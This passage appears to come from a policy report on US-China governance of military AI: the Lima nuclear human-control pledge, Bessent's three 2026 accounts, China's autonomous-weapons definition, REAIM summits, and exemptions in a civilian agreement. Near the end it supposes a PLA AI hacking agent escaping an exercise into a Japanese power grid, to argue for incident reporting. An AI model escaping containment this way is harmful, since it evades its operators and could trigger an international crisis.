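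The PLA keeps its AI systems secret, and it can use civilian developers' open models without their agreement because anyone can download them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek.

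### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one-sentence promise is the most specific that China and the United States have made to each other in writing on military AI. The wording is the White House's, but China's official account made the same point. The presidents also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not sign anything.

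The two governments took at least a year to agree on the sentence. Press reports had predicted a pledge of this kind before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, but at that meeting they agreed only to hold talks on AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022, that humans would control every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China suspended its arms control talks with Washington in July, and in September it declined to endorse a text from a summit in Seoul that included human control over nuclear weapons.

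Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence. Neither government has explained what changed. Biden was about to leave office, and both sides may have wanted an agreement to announce at their last meeting. The promise also required China to give up little, because the Party insists on absolute control of its army and has no reason to let a computer start a nuclear war.

The Lima promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. A human still had control, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. An AI system that gave commanders a more convincing false alarm would be just as dangerous, and using it would not break the Lima promise. The danger will grow if China prepares to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon says it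 is doing. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so China's leaders might have only ten minutes to question the warning.

The sentence also doesn't define "human control", cover other weapons or provide any way to check compliance.

Little followed in public. A month after Lima, the US Congress adopted a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This largely restated American practice. China has published no comparable order or doctrine. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control called for human control of weapons, and for quality control and risk response in military AI. But AI Safety in China found that the nuclear section, an obvious place to repeat the promise, did not mention risks from AI. The PLA may still have issued a secret order, since armed forces rarely publish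 instructions on nuclear command.

The promise didn't lead to a regular channel either. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, proposed building on the promise with an official dialogue about military AI. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reported that more than a year later the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still calling for pragmatic talks on AI warfare.

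### Bessent's three versions

On 20 November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much wider agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

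These versions would have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first version would forbid that. The third would let a general order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

Neither government's written statements after the meeting include the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The subject probably came up, because American delegates told a UN conference in Geneva that week that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. But in 2024 both governments published the same promise, whereas in 2026 only the American side described one.

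McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. Bessent's first version would prove that prediction wrong, but the third is compatible with it, since neither army plans to let a machine start a war on its own.

### A ban on weapons that few armies want

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle for a decade. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) backed a legally binding protocol. In 2018, Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. On the day of that statement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

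How much China would actually ban depends on its definition. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the five features that China listed in 2018:

1. The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

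China's working paper (2022) used the same features to describe "unacceptable" weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* explains that China considers a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five. A ban on such weapons would therefore not cover a drone that finds and attacks tanks without human approval, if its operator could call it back. Commanders want to be able to call off an attack, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate killing, so the ban would barely restrict the PLA. Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality would also leave non-lethal autonomous weapons unrestricted.

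According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would also not support a binding treaty until "conditions are ripe", meaning once countries have agreed on definitions and scope. The institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, concludes that this leaves room for autonomous weapons under human supervision. American policy leaves similar room, since the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

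### Geneva and the military AI summits

China prefers to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which China's *Working paper* (2025) calls a "crucial platform". The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

At a UN review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. After an all-night session, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and that accord may not be binding.

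China was not the main obstacle in the UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Russia obstructed the talks from the first day. The United States looked for a compromise but resisted a binding treaty, as did Britain, France, Germany and Japan. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites campaigners who counted the United States, Israel and Russia among only about a dozen opponents of binding rules.

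China's support is hard to interpret, because a government risks nothing by supporting a treaty it expects Russia to block. That support would be more convincing if China dropped the requirement that a banned weapon have all five features.

Governments that want to move faster can join a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produces non-binding texts. The choices China and the United States have made there, and on related texts, show how their positions have shifted.

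| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led declaration on responsible military AI, 2023 | Did not join | Led it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted for |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Human control over nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
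| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Binding protocol on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Expressed support or willingness | Resisted |

China endorsed the general call to action in The Hague but not the more specific text in Seoul. The United States was more willing than China until 2024 and has since become just as reluctant. Neither country endorsed the declaration at the A Coruña summit, but this was not unusual, since only 35 of the 85 governments there did.

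### What PLA writers say about arms control and unreliable AI

McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. The word sounds more hostile in English than in Chinese, where *douzheng* (斗争) is everyday Party language that officials also use for the campaign against corruption. McGuire also describes a more revealing belief among these strategists, that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. An officer who believes this will be suspicious of any American proposal to limit military AI, however reasonable its terms.

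Other Chinese military writers worry about the technology itself. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles by military and defence-industry specialists. Many doubted that AI was trustworthy enough to use without close human supervision, and some feared that a faulty system could escalate a crisis. They also complained of a shortage of good military data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data for training models.

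In July 2025 *PLA Daily*, the army's own newspaper, published an article warning that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident in battle. The article called for research into the ethical and legal problems.

One officer could easily hold both views. Someone who fears that a drone will attack its own side has good reason to test it thoroughly, but no more reason to admit a foreign inspector. The specialists in Bresnick's sample were also mostly trying to make AI work for the PLA, and they do not decide what the PLA buys.

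The PLA's command culture also provides reasons both to restrict military AI and to adopt it. A weapon that ignores orders threatens the Party's control over the army. However, the PLA has a slogan, the "five incapables", for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that advises such officers is attractive, but an officer who lacks confidence may approve whatever it recommends, so a human would be involved in the decision without exercising much judgment.

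### Sun Chenghao's plan to widen and deepen Lima

Concordia AI reports that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has proposed building on the Lima promise. China and the United States would bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the UN. They would also turn it into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines within those systems.

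Widening the promise to the countries Sun names would add a new commitment only from Russia, because Britain and France have been politically bound by stronger wording since 2022. Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests it would be slow to agree. China could achieve more, without new negotiations, by adopting the 2022 wording itself. That wording includes "informing" a decision, which covers the warning systems that the Lima sentence omits.

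Sun's second idea is more useful. The rules could, for example, require people to confirm an AI warning with a different kind of sensor before it reaches the leadership, and forbid AI systems from transmitting launch orders. Specialists could also agree on how to test warning systems for false alarms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University likewise lists red lines in nuclear command as a subject suitable for cooperation.

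Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, so neither could verify that the other was following such rules. Verification matters less here than elsewhere, because a false alarm in Beijing could destroy China as well as the United States, which gives China a strong reason to follow a good rule even when unobserved. The rules would still help by giving Chinese officers specific questions to ask the people who build their software. However, the two governments would need to send officers from their nuclear forces to write the rules, and the Treasury and the Commerce Ministry have no such officers.

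### Could a civilian agreement exempt the armed forces?

An agreement could exempt the armed forces from some rules more easily than from others. Safety tests before public release would still be worthwhile even with a military exemption, because they are meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. The PLA could remove the safeguards from its own copy of a model without giving anyone else access to it.

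A limit on training is much harder to combine with a military exemption, because a company could move a forbidden training run into a military data centre. The governments could cap the computing power each army may keep outside the agreement, but without inspectors they would have to check the cap by satellite. Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 chips or more, and a site of that size needs days to pass 10²⁴ operations but years to reach 10²⁷. An exemption of that size would therefore make MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ meaningless, but would weaken a limit of 10²⁷ much less. Several hidden sites working together would make the problem worse.

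The PLA's reliance on civilian technology would help a little. If no Chinese company could train a model above the limit, the PLA would have to build its own, which would require engineers as well as chips. That would slow it down, though a leadership determined to cheat could reassign engineers to the work.

Nuclear inspections offer a model for a narrower exemption. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it is withdrawing and bring the material back under inspection afterwards. Armed forces could declare how many AI chips they hold without revealing what they use them for. Both the PLA and the Pentagon would probably object, because even the number would be useful to an enemy.

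Incident reporting is the rule that most needs to cover the military. Suppose a PLA AI hacking agent escaped from an exercise and entered the computers of a Japanese power company. Japan and the United States might mistake this for the start of an attack, and a rule that covered only civilian developers would not require anyone in China to warn them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger. Their 1971 agreement, which did not limit weapons or require inspections, committed them to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

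Such an arrangement is probably the most the PLA would accept soon, and even that would depend on its willingness to talk during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.
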